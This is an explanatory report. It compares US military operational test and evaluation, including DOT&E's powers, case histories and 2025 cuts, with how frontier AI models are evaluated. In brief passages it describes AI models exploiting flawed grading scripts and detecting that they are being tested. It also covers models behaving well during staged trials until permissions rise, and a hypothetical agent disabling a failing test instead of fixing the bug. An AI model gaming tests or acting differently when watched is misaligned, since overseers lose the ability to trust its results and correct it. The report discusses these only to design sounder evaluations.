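# What military operational test and evaluation offers frontier AI model evaluation

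## Military testing and frontier model evaluation: the basic terms

Test and evaluation (T&E) means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging that data against stated criteria. Armed forces do it before they buy a weapon in quantity, and the United States has an extensive system of laws, agencies and test ranges for it. AI developers do something comparable before releasing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how it behaves when it works unsupervised. Military testing is decades older than model evaluation, so the younger field may be able to borrow from it. However, the two fields have separate vocabularies and sometimes use the same word for different things.

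The US Department of Defense, which runs military testing, has had a second name since September 2025, when President Trump's executive order *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025) allowed it to use "Department of War" as a secondary title. Its legal name remains the Department of Defense until Congress changes it. The House passed a bill to do so in July 2026 (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming*, 2026), but in late October the department's spokesman was still urging Congress to make the new name law (EconoTimes, *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*, 2026). "The Pentagon", the name of its headquarters building, refers to the department under either title.

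### Who does what in a weapons program

Testing produces data, for instance that a missile hit seven of ten targets in heavy rain. Evaluation means judging what that result implies for the people who will rely on the missile. Deciding whether to field it is a separate step, in which an official weighs the evaluation against cost, schedule and the urgency of the need. The official may buy a weapon with known faults because the troops have nothing better.

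The Department of Defense divides this work among several parties. Its instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (December 2024) sets out their duties. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the department's buyers, lists no later revision of the instruction.

The contractor is the company that designs and builds the weapon, and it runs the first tests. The program manager is the official responsible for developing and buying the weapon within budget and on schedule, and must also find resources for testing and leave time to fix any faults the tests find. Because every serious fault causes a delay that the program manager must explain, the operational test agency is outside the program. Each military department has its own agency, which plans and runs tests in realistic conditions and reports directly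 to the head of the service.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above the agencies, and the name refers to both the official and the office. DOT&E keeps a list of programs under its oversight, including the most expensive ones and others that provide a critical combat capability or attract strong interest in Congress. It approves the test plan for these programs before testing starts, analyses the data separately from the test agency, and reports to the Secretary and to Congress. Congress created the office in 1983. The Pentagon cut it back in 2025 and has since ended public weapons-testing reports, as Terrill reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

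The milestone decision authority is the official who decides whether a program can move from one phase to the next and who approves full production. The Pentagon is reorganising this job. In November 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that authority would run directly from the program manager to a "portfolio acquisition executive" in charge of a group of related programs, according to Lopez's *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (2026). The Air Force now has such executives for all 17 of its portfolios, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*. They received milestone decision authority in July 2026, with exceptions for certain large or specially designated programs, which AFACPO, an Air Force acquisition office, lists in *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition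 Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* lets the same executives move money and adjust a system's features to deliver on time and under budget. So for many Air Force weapons, the person who approves production is also responsible for delivering them quickly. This makes an independent test report more useful, though probably less welcome.

### What a weapon has to show

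Testers look for four properties, and an armoured vehicle that carries marines from ship to shore can illustrate all of them.

Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in realistic conditions, with an enemy interfering. An amphibious vehicle, for example, is effective if a platoon can use it to land on a defended beach and take the road behind it while the enemy jams the platoon's radios. Testers measure the platoon and its vehicles together, so a well-built vehicle that confuses its crew will do badly.

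Operational suitability is the degree to which a force can deploy a system and keep it working in the field. It covers reliability, maintenance, safety, transport and training. An amphibious vehicle that needs a mechanic after every trip through the surf is unsuitable, even if it performs well in combat.

Survivability is the degree to which a system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. For example, a vehicle that hits a mine has survived in this sense if its crew are unhurt and it can still drive. Attacks also include cyberattacks and electronic interference.

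Lethality is the degree to which a weapon can destroy its target or put it out of action. For the vehicle's gun, testers might count how many rounds it takes to stop an enemy truck at a given range.

The Marine Corps' Amphibious Combat Vehicle is a real vehicle of this kind, and it took the ordinary route from contract to fielding. That route, as laid out in DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, begins with studies and prototypes. After the development contract, the contractor completes the design and builds a whole working system. Most developmental testing, which looks for faults and checks the system against its specification, happens in this phase, according to the National Academies' *Overview of the Defense*. The milestone decision authority then permits low-rate initial production, a small first batch. Typical users take vehicles from that batch into operational testing to see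 whether they can accomplish the mission. Contractor staff may take part only as far as they would in a real deployment, so the engineers who built the vehicle cannot give it extra help. A major program may not go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has sent its report to the Secretary and to Congress. The authority then decides on full-rate production, and the vehicle goes out to units in large numbers. A statement published by the Senate Armed Services Committee cites the Amphibious Combat Vehicle as a program that handled this process well, because its managers expected testers to find problems, set aside resources to solve them, and corrected deficiencies before the operational test.

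The rule about DOT&E's report lets an official approve production of a weapon that did poorly in testing, but only after the Secretary and Congress have the findings. Earlier in a program, a planning document called the integrated decision support key also ties decisions to evidence. Under the Department of Defense instruction, it matches each coming decision with the test data and simulation results needed to make it. Testers and managers therefore argue about what evidence would be enough before they have seen any.

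### How developers test frontier models

In AI, "evaluation" usually means the test itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's members, uses "evaluation" for a structured test of a model in one domain and "assessment" for the whole procedure, including tests and analysis. A military tester would call the first "testing" and reserve "evaluation" for the judgement that follows.

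Developers test models for dangerous capabilities and undesirable behaviour, and they test how strong the safeguards around a model are. The Forum's account covers dangerous capabilities, chiefly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattack, and autonomous AI research. The work starts with threat modelling, in which developers and outside experts write down, step by step, how a given harm could come about. They then design tests around those steps.

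The method that requires the fewest resources is comparison with an earlier model, which the Forum calls a relative capability assessment. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) than a model the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new model adds little risk. If the two score about the same, and the older model was safe because of particular safeguards, the same safeguards should be enough for the new one. This reasoning suits models somewhat behind the frontier. It is much less useful for a model that outscores all its predecessors, and useless once every recent model scores near the top of the benchmark.

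For stronger models, developers can run a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a skill that most attackers would fail without, such as laboratory technique for a novice trying to produce a pathogen. Testers then measure whether the model can supply that skill. If it cannot, the bottleneck would remain even if everyone had the model. This conclusion depends on how well the experts chose the bottleneck.

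A threat simulation assessment avoids that assumption by running through a large part of the scenario. Novices attempt a safe imitation of the central steps, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates is an estimate of how much the model contributes. Such studies need many participants and careful design. In principle, a developer moves from comparison to bottlenecks to simulation as each less demanding method fails to rule out danger. The Forum notes that in practice developers often run the methods in parallel or move back and forth between them.

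All these methods depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. A failed test is reassuring about a model's capability only if the model failed because it lacks the skill, rather than because the tester prompted it badly or its training led it to refuse.

Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. A tester might give it a programming task with a flawed grading script and count how often it exploits the flaw instead of solving the problem. The Forum does not cover whether a model is aligned, but mentions that some developers assess the *ability* to deceive and to undermine human control. A model might be quite capable of deception but almost never practise it, so developers need separate evidence of ability and inclination.

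Safeguards are measures that keep users from reaching a dangerous capability the model has, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. A red team, a group that plays the adversary, tests safeguards by trying to get past them. Safeguards can hold up well in this test even when a capability test finds that the model has very dangerous capabilities, and a release can depend on both results.

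Developers run most of these tests themselves. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, run others, sometimes before release. One of the larger evaluators is the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes how staff fitted their work into the short time before a launch. They began with automated tests that took a few days. A concerning or surprising result triggered one to two weeks of manual work, and a serious one could lead to several weeks of expert red-teaming and studies with human participants. The staff also thought the science was too young for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe.

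Developers publish test results mainly in system cards, documents that describe a new model, the tests it went through and its safeguards. Inside the company, developers use the results to apply a safety framework, a set of guidelines that connects test results with decisions about development and release. By April 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published such a framework. In it, the developer names in advance certain capabilities whose risks it considers intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon. If tests indicate that a model has reached one of these capability thresholds, some frameworks require particular safeguards or security measures, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

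These thresholds resemble the Pentagon's decision key in that someone commits beforehand to what the evidence will mean. The roles are divided differently, however, because a frontier developer builds the model, manages its schedule, runs most of the tests, sets the thresholds and makes the release decision. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, which is about as much separation as one company can achieve on its own.

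### When a military practice is worth borrowing

The Pentagon developed its practices in response to particular problems, and they worked under certain conditions, so the fact that AI developers lack a military institution is not enough reason to copy it. Deciding whether to copy a practice requires knowing what problem it solved, whether people who evaluate frontier models have the same problem, and whether the conditions that made it work are present.

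The independent test agency solved the problem that the people who build and buy a weapon want it to pass. Evaluators of frontier models have the same problem, arguably in a worse form, since one company fills nearly every role, and they work under much less favourable conditions. A test agency belongs to the armed service that will use the weapon, and for a major program full production has to wait for DOT&E's report. An outside evaluator usually needs the developer's cooperation to see a model before release, and the developer can generally release it without the evaluator's findings.

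The concept of operational effectiveness applies less fully to model evaluation. It addresses the problem that a weapon can meet its specification and still fail in battle. Model evaluators face a similar problem, since a benchmark score is weak evidence of what a person could accomplish with the model. But operational testers start with a known mission and known users, as they do for a landing vehicle, while a general-purpose model reaches a vast public that will use it for purposes nobody listed. Threat scenarios can partly substitute for a mission by describing what an attacker would try to do, but they work only for harms that somebody has thought of.

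Military testers also rely on the test article (the exact system or component under test) matching what the troops will get and behaving the same way on the range as off it. A frontier model may detect that it is being tested (an ability called evaluation awareness), and it may change soon after release. The AI Security Institute listed model updates, new tools such as web search, and newly opened access to fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task) as reasons to test again. It added that outsiders may discover a new way to draw abilities out of an unchanged model, a reason with no close parallel for a landing vehicle.

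## Developmental and operational testing

The US Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two phases that do not overlap, developmental and then operational, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of how the service should test AI. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers. One that passes but then fails operational testing returns to the engineers, who recheck it against its specification and contract.

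Developmental testing begins with components and works up through subsystems to the complete system. It also covers how hardware and software fit together and whether the production process turns out sound units. Contractor and government testers compare their measurements with figures in the contract, and for an aircraft they focus largely on whether it is safe to fly. Operational testers, who work for the government, start from the mission and examine tactics as well as equipment.

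### From the test plan to the report

At the start of a program, the program manager sets up a test team that includes developmental and operational testers, future users, intelligence staff who know the likely threats, and specialists in fields such as statistics. The team's main product is the test and evaluation master plan. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) prescribes its contents. The plan describes the missions units will carry out with the system, where they will operate and what enemies they will face. It then lists the tests, their cost and known limitations, and the measures and criteria the system must meet before each decision in the program. Each phase also has entrance and exit criteria, as DAU notes, so everyone knows beforehand what would stop the program from moving on.

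An early version of the plan goes to the companies bidding for the contract. This matters because the contract has to give testers access to the winner's test data, facilities and simulation tools. If the system includes AI, the contract must also cover the data used to train the algorithms. Testers have much less leverage to ask for these things after the company has signed.

Where DOT&E must approve the plan, its approval also covers the expected funding. Smaller operational assessments can use prototypes to give early warning of problems, but in major programs they cannot replace the main test, initial operational test and evaluation.

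A readiness review comes just before the operational test. Under the Department of Defense instruction on operational testing, reviewers examine the developmental test results, the remaining technical risks, the safety certifications and the entrance criteria. They can then hold back a system that is likely to fail for known reasons, rather than waste an expensive trial on it.

The trial uses units built with the parts, tools and processes intended for full production, together with the maintenance manuals that troops will receive. Trained operators run complete missions with all the other equipment they would need in the field. For programs under its oversight, DOT&E must agree to any changes if the test agency cannot carry out the whole plan. If the team loses data that the plan requires, the test stays incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement.

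Afterwards the test agency reports on the test conditions and limitations, along with its evaluation and recommendations, in time for the program's next decision. DOT&E's own report also covers whether the test was adequate, so DOT&E may conclude that nobody can yet tell how good the system is.

### Why good engineering results may not carry over

DOT&E gave roughly that answer about the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), Army goggles based on Microsoft's HoloLens headset that combined low-light sensors with a display in front of the soldier's eyes. Before the main trial in 2022, the developers had worked to improve display quality. DOT&E found that the improvement varied from one unit to the next and did not help soldiers detect and recognise the enemy any better.

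An infantry company then carried out some missions with the goggles and others with its current equipment, and was more successful with the current equipment. Soldiers wearing the goggles hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Some had headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and more than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours, Stars and Stripes (2022) reported. Nickolas Guertin, then director of DOT&E, did not call the device a failure but wanted improvements before the Army fielded it more widely, according to Federal Times' *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022).

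Earlier trials with soldiers had already exposed deficiencies in the goggles, and DOT&E later wrote that it "could not determine" their operational effectiveness from the 2022 trial. The case still shows that a component can improve without helping a unit carry out its mission. A display can meet every specification for properties such as brightness and resolution and still make soldiers sick on a long patrol. Specifications also omit the comparison that matters most to a unit, which is with the equipment it already has.

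The program office then checked technical improvements in a later version at events that DOT&E says were not meant to represent operations. The Army cancelled the operational assessment planned for April 2025 and, according to DOT&E, does not intend to test, produce or field any version of IVAS. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army to place nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets in storage*, the Pentagon spent $1.8 billion on development, and nearly 10,000 headsets are going into storage.

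### Operators as part of the system

Whether goggles cause headaches depends on the soldiers wearing them as well as on the goggles, and operational testers treat both as part of the system they are testing. In cybersecurity tests, for example, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) also includes maintainers, the help desk, training and support documents. If a mechanic follows a faulty manual and the vehicle breaks down, the system has failed, even though every part met its specification.

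Operators can change which of two AI products performs better. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) points out that an algorithm with 95% reliability may do worse in practice than one with 90% if people struggle to compensate for its errors. Suppose that each algorithm labels 1,000 images. The 95% algorithm makes 50 errors but doesn't flag uncertain cases, so its operators correct only 10 and leave 40. The 90% algorithm makes 100 errors but flags its uncertain cases, and its operators correct 80 and leave 20. Operators can also overrule correct answers, a possibility that Helmer and colleagues say testers often overlook.

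Measuring such effects is difficult because testing an AI requires many test points and people can run only a few. Developers commonly try an algorithm on thousands of cases because it will encounter many different situations. For most systems, a trial with people has tens of participants at best, according to Helmer and colleagues. If each of 30 participants completes one session, a failure that occurs in 1% of sessions has about a 74% chance of never appearing. Simulated operators would help, but nobody has yet validated a simulation of people well enough for this purpose.

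A partial solution is to run the AI alone on thousands of cases and then give people a selection of them. Testers measure how often each kind of error occurs in the large run and how often people catch it in the small one. They can combine the two rates to estimate how often people will miss errors. The selection has to contain a higher share of errors than normal, or participants would rarely see any. But people who see many errors become more suspicious than they would be in a job where errors are rare, so the estimate will probably be too optimistic. Some participants should therefore work with the ordinary mix of cases, even though this yields less data per hour.

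### Testing earlier, and the risk to independence

Tests with people also tend to come late in development, when changes are hard to make. This is an old complaint about operational testing, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised it again recently. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that major programs take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. It says programs start with optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform. Tests expose the problems years later, and the program then has to spend more, take longer or scale back its goals.

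GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies. These companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles and collect user feedback throughout. They also use digital twins, which are computer models that exchange data with a particular real system. GAO found some of these practices in the Pentagon's policies for software and for urgent needs, but they were largely absent from the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending.

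Officials from nearly half the programs whose documents GAO reviewed said they had not sought testers' input while drawing up the acquisition strategy, the overall plan for developing and buying the system. Air Force testers told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers said many programs choose to delay testing while they deal with other problems.

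GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly to require early input from testers, repeated and integrated testing, and continuous feedback from users. The Pentagon initially agreed with seven and partly with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, a requirement for formal agreements on user input, because it thought its existing policy on working with fleet operators was enough. The Pentagon and the Navy also objected that GAO was blaming testing for delays. GAO replied that it did not intend to, and that delays had several causes, including technical problems discovered late. GAO's tracking page still lists all 13 recommendations as open. As of March 2026, most of the policy revisions were planned for between the end of 2026 and January 2028.

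AI strengthens the case for merging developmental and operational testing. The National Academies concluded that a clear division between the two phases does not work for AI, because a deployed model is certain to encounter conditions that its training data did not represent. Its developers must then retrain it and test it again. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in input can change the output. It calls for testers to be involved from the start of development. The guidebook's first edition leaves generative AI, the category that includes most frontier models, to later editions.

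Testers who help write the requirements and comment on every prototype may lose some independence. They acquire a stake in the design, and they may come to rely on data that the contractor collected under conditions it chose. The Department of Defense tries to limit this by letting developmental and operational testing share test events while keeping their evaluations separate. Before collecting any shared data, the operational test agency must set criteria for accepting developmental results. It must also review results it has already accepted if later hardware or software changes may have affected them. A dedicated operational test then has to cover whatever the shared events did not.

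Applying these rules requires enough qualified people. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that some of the remaining staff now cover types of weapons they lack expertise in.

Frontier developers already test during development, so they need the Pentagon's reform less than they need the safeguards around it. An outside evaluator could examine early versions of a model but still state in advance which of the developer's results it would accept, then run its own final test.

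### A worked example: a software agent

The two abridged plans below show what a developmental and an operational test of a hypothetical product might look like. The product is a frontier model sold as a software agent that reads bug reports, changes a customer's code and submits the fix for approval. All the numbers are invented.

| | Developmental plan | Operational plan |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | The vendor's test engineers | An outside evaluator |
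| Test article | Release candidate in an isolated copy of the code | Release version with default settings, manuals and normal customer support |
| People | Engineers who know the agent well | Twelve programming teams at typical customer firms |
| Tasks | 2,000 old bugs with known fixes, each tried five times | Whatever bugs arrive over six weeks, with the agent in use on alternate weeks |
| Measures | Bugs fixed, other features broken, attempts to exceed permissions | Staff hours per accepted fix, faults found within 30 days, harmful actions outside the task |
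| Criteria set in advance | At least 80% fixed, at most 2% breaking something else, no attempt to exceed permissions | At least 10% fewer staff hours, no increase in later faults, no serious harmful action |
| Product | A list of faults to repair and a case for the readiness review | A report to the vendor and prospective buyers |

Suppose the agent fixes 85% of the old bugs and meets the other developmental criteria. A programmer needs three hours for a typical fix without the agent. With it, the programmer spends half an hour describing the problem and an hour and a half checking the result, plus three hours doing the job by hand when the agent fails. If it failed 15% of the time, as in the developmental test, the average would be 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.45 hours, a saving of about 18%.

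At the customer firms, however, the bug reports are vague, and much of the code has no automatic tests to guide the agent. The agent fails 40% of the time. The average time rises to 2 + 0.40 × 3 = 3.2 hours, so the teams would be slightly faster without it. As with the Army's goggles, testers see this only because the plan includes a comparison with the old way of working.

The operational trial can also uncover faults in how people use the agent. By the fourth week, some programmers may be approving its changes after a glance. Others may have given it their own passwords, because setting up restricted access takes an afternoon. In the developmental test the agent never tried to exceed its permissions, but the engineers had chosen those permissions carefully. With a programmer's password, it could delete a live customer database without exceeding its permissions. The vendor might respond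 by changing the default settings or the instructions rather than the model.

### Raising the stakes in steps

Such a trial could itself do serious damage if the agent worked on live systems from the first day. To limit this risk, Pistillo and Stix (2025) propose that an agency test a model in controlled settings first, and go on to operational testing only if the model appears reliable and controllable enough there. Their memorandum, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, is addressed to US defence and intelligence agencies and concerns models that might evade human oversight.

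Operational testing would then begin where the model has few tools and permissions and a mistake would have little effect. Pistillo and Stix give automating documents as an example of a low-stakes setting. The stakes would rise gradually, and the model would work with unclassified information before classified information. If it did something worrying, the testers would send the problem back to developmental testing. Before any of this, the agency would state in the test master plan what failure rates it could accept. Pistillo and Stix do not think the science yet supports a precise threshold, so they treat these rates as a way to identify clearly intolerable results.

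In the first stage, the software agent might be allowed only to read code and suggest fixes. In the second, it could edit a copy, then in later stages make minor changes to the live product and finally deploy larger ones. Suppose that at the second stage it disables a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The evaluator saves the agent's full context at that point, and the vendor's engineers rerun the situation thousands of times with small variations. Pistillo and Stix suggest a similar procedure for outputs that a monitoring system flags as suspicious. Rerunning incidents also eases the shortage of human participants, because one incident in the field can supply many automated tests.

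Staging is weakest at the step from one stage to the next, because good behaviour with few permissions is limited evidence about behaviour with many. A model with few permissions has had no opportunity to do most of the things that would worry an evaluator. A model that can tell a trial from real work could also behave well at every stage until the last. Staging limits the damage from problems that testers discover along the way, but they must still partly guess how the model will behave after the final increase in permissions.

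### Whether a general-purpose model has a mission

A sceptic could reply that the software agent is too easy an example because it has a job. The model underneath it may write code for one customer and summarise medical records for another, so there is no mission to test the model against.

Military testers face a mild form of this difficulty with any system that has several uses, such as a truck. The master plan draws partly on a mission profile, which the Department of Defense describes as showing a system's types of use and how often each is likely to occur. Testers can divide their trials accordingly. A developer with an earlier model on the market could draw up a profile from that model's usage records and give more trials to the common uses.

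Another problem with the objection is that operational effectiveness is a property of a unit equipped with a system, not of the system alone. A hospital department or a bank's fraud team has a mission even if its software does not. The best time for an operational test is therefore when somebody turns the model into a product or is about to rely on it. Buyers would then be responsible for many operational tests, as they are in the armed forces. A small firm could not afford its own six-week trial, but an evaluator could run one for a group of similar customers.

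The objection is still partly right, because some users will find purposes that no profile included, and a developer that releases a model to the public cannot wait for every customer to test it. A profile also gives rare uses almost no weight, which is reasonable for a truck but can miss dangerous uses of a model. If one user in ten million wants help making a pathogen, a test that follows the profile will practically never include that request, even though the harm could outweigh everything else in the profile.

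### Typical performance and the upper limit

Operational tests measure what ordinary trained users typically achieve with the standard product. Rare and dangerous uses call for a different measurement, so tests for dangerous capabilities are designed to find the most that anyone could get out of the model with skill, money and patience.

A model's typical performance can differ greatly from what an attacker can achieve with it, even on the same task. Suppose a test of typical performance finds that a model breaks into a type of computer system on 5% of attempts. An attacker who can see at once whether an attempt has worked may keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Better instructions or specialised tools could raise that chance further.

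An evaluator who reports typical performance as if it were the upper limit will underestimate the danger. Reporting the upper limit as if it were typical makes a product look more useful than it is, as when a vendor advertises the result its best engineers got on their fiftieth try.

Studies in which novices attempt a dangerous task with a model's help fall somewhere between developmental and operational tests. They resemble operational tests because the participants are the sort of people who might really make the attempt, but the results apply only to attackers with about the same skill and persistence as the participants.

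The difference affects who should take part in the test. Operational testers restrict help from the contractor's engineers, but an evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's capability needs the developer's best engineers to help with elicitation, since an attacker may eventually discover the same techniques. The software agent that failed to save its customers any time could still be very good at breaking into networks when experts use it.

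## Independent military test agencies: powers, record and recent cuts

Operational test results are often unwelcome to the armed service that ordered the weapon, and Congress has been trying since 1971 to keep the services from hiding them. A law passed that year required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress. According to the National Academies, the Deputy Secretary of Defense then told each service to give its operational tests to a command that was independent of a system's developers and eventual users and reported to the service's chief of staff. These commands became the operational test agencies.

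They still belonged to the service, so a chief of staff who had argued in Congress for a new gun received the test results first and had good reason to interpret them favorably. The Pentagon officials who reviewed the tests provided little check because they worked for the under secretary in charge of developing weapons.

### Why Congress created DOT&E

By the early 1980s, legislators from both parties wanted a test official whom neither the services nor the developers could overrule. They cited, among other examples, the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat in Vietnam. Troops had received it without adequate testing, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that campaigns for independent weapons testing. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross to Secretary Hegseth (Office of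 Senator Warren, 2026). The law creating DOT&E was enacted in September 1983, but the first director, John Krings, did not take office until 1985.

One of the first weapons to reach Krings was the Sergeant York, a gun meant to protect tanks from low-flying aircraft and helicopters. To save time, the Army had built it from existing parts: 40-millimetre guns, a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter, and old tank hulls. The Army began buying production vehicles in 1982, before testing the gun thoroughly in realistic conditions.

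In 1985, soldiers used the guns to defend armoured units against aircraft and helicopters in mock battles in California. Krings reported to Congress that the Sergeant York improved on the gun it was to replace but did not protect the force adequately. It was also out of action too often to be suitable. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August. The Pentagon had already spent about $1.8 billion, and Weinberger thought the improvement too small to justify spending roughly $3 billion more.

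Warren and Norcross list the Sergeant York among the scandals that led Congress to create DOT&E. Early trials had gone badly before the law passed, but the tests that ended the program came afterward. Krings could not cancel the gun, and by 1985 it had so many critics that Weinberger might have canceled it anyway. DOT&E contributed an official finding that went to Congress as well as to the Secretary, which made it hard for the Army to dispute what had happened in the trials.

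Another dispute concerned the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry along with fuel, ammunition and anti-tank missiles. James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, wanted to fire Soviet weapons at fully loaded Bradleys to learn what would happen to the people inside. The Army preferred computer models and tests of separate parts. It argued that everyone already knew a large missile would get through the armour, and that destroying complete vehicles was an expensive way to confirm it. According to Burton's memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), the Army's early tests used weak warheads and vehicles with water in their fuel tanks.

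Under pressure from Congress, the Army then tested loaded Bradleys. The tests showed how a hit could set off the stored ammunition and send fragments of armour through the crew compartment. The Army moved some of the ammunition, lined the hull to catch fragments, and gave later versions more armour. These changes made the vehicle safer, and the Bradley programme continued after testing, unlike the Sergeant York.

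In October 1986, Congress made live-fire testing a general requirement. The rule is now section 4172 of Title 10, the part of US law on the armed forces (GovInfo, *Title 10*). A major system with features that protect its users must undergo realistic survivability tests before full production. A vehicle under test must carry all the flammable and explosive materials it would normally carry in combat, so testers cannot fill its fuel tanks with water. The tests must happen early enough for engineers to correct the design, and any later upgrade likely to affect survivability significantly must also be tested. In 1994, Congress gave DOT&E the job of monitoring live-fire testing.

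### How the law protects the director's independence

Sections 139 and 4171 of Title 10 contain most of DOT&E's other powers. Under section 139, as set out in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent, on the basis of fitness and without regard to political affiliation. The President may also remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director has little other protection against dismissal.

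The director and staff are independent of every Pentagon official responsible for acquisition, and the director may take views directly to the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary without anyone's approval. The notes in GovInfo's *Title 10* show that the director originally reported to the Secretary personally, with no review in between. Congress deleted that provision in 1993 and added the right to communicate directly in 1994.

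Section 139 lets the director see any Pentagon records and data that the director considers necessary, and send observers to any operational test. The services must promptly hand over their operational test results. They must also provide data on the simulations they propose to use, including the data supporting each simulation's accreditation. Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation is good enough for its purpose. The director may only advise on developmental testing, so DOT&E should not end up judging a design that it helped to shape.

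Section 4171 restricts both the contractor's influence on the evaluation and its staff's part in the test. A company that helped to develop the system may not help to set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. DOT&E may hire such a company to advise on the test only if the director states in writing that there are enough safeguards to keep it impartial. The Pentagon's inspector general reviews each waiver. The program pays for its own tests, which could tempt a manager to spend less on them, but the director decides how many units of a major system the testers get. These rules appear in GovInfo's *Title 10*.

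The Secretary and the defence committees in Congress receive identical copies of the director's report on the test. The Secretary may attach comments but may not edit the report.

The director must also send Congress an annual report by 31 January, covering all operational and live-fire testing and any waivers of test plan requirements. If the report is classified or restricted, the director must send an unclassified version with it. The services may comment in an appendix, but if they miss the deadline, the director can issue the report without their comments.

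### What DOT&E can block and what it can only report

| Decision | What DOT&E can do | Who can go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Start operational testing of a major program | Block it by withholding written approval of the plan and its funding | Nobody, unless the program has a legal exemption |
| Enter full-rate production | Delay the decision until it has reported | The milestone decision authority, once Congress has the report |
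| Use the system in operations before that decision | Report as soon as practicable afterwards | The Department of Defense |
| Waive full live-fire testing | Monitor and review what testing takes place | The Secretary, by certifying to Congress that the tests would be unreasonably expensive and impractical |
| Set test budgets | Recommend changes | The Secretary |
| Run developmental tests | Give advice | The program manager |

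DOT&E can veto only the test plan, but that veto is strong because a major program cannot reach full production without completing its operational test. If a service plans too few trials, or none against a capable enemy, DOT&E can keep the test from starting. The service also cannot substitute a computer model, because an assessment based entirely on simulation or program documents does not count as the required test.

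Once DOT&E has approved the plan, most of its influence comes from its reports. Officials who approve a weapon despite a poor result know that Congress has the same finding and can question them about it or withhold money.

To meet urgent needs, Section 4171 also lets the Pentagon field a system, or release money to buy it, before the formal decision on full production. DOT&E must then report quickly on whatever testing has been done. Live-fire rules are looser still. The Secretary may waive the tests but must explain how the department will evaluate survivability instead, and the President may suspend the rules in wartime.

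### The services' own agencies, and the British arrangement

The services' agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, find the troops, instruments and range time for operational tests. For programs outside DOT&E's oversight, the service agency is usually the only independent operational tester, and it decides how many units of the system it needs for the test. For these programs, the agency's independence depends mainly on the head of the service.

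Britain has test bodies of this kind but no statutory equivalent of DOT&E. Trials units in the armed forces try out equipment with its users, and the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory gives scientific advice. QinetiQ, a company once part of the Ministry of Defence, runs many of the test ranges under a long contract. The ministry's safety regulators are separate from the officials who buy equipment, and the aviation regulator can ground aircraft. But these regulators judge whether equipment is safe, not whether it would be effective in combat.

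Parliament gets much of its independent information from the National Audit Office, which examines how the Ministry of Defence manages programs but does not supervise trials. The weakness of this arrangement became clear with Ajax, an armoured vehicle whose noise and vibration harmed soldiers during trials. A 2021 review by the ministry's own safety director found that officials had not acted on earlier warnings from specialists. An official required to send the same findings to ministers and Parliament, as DOT&E does to the US defense secretary and Congress, might have brought those warnings out sooner.

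### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by statute. The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and allowed it only one senior executive. It ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Breaking Defense reported that 106 of the 126 posts were filled before the cut. Warren and Norcross put the budget cut at almost 80%.

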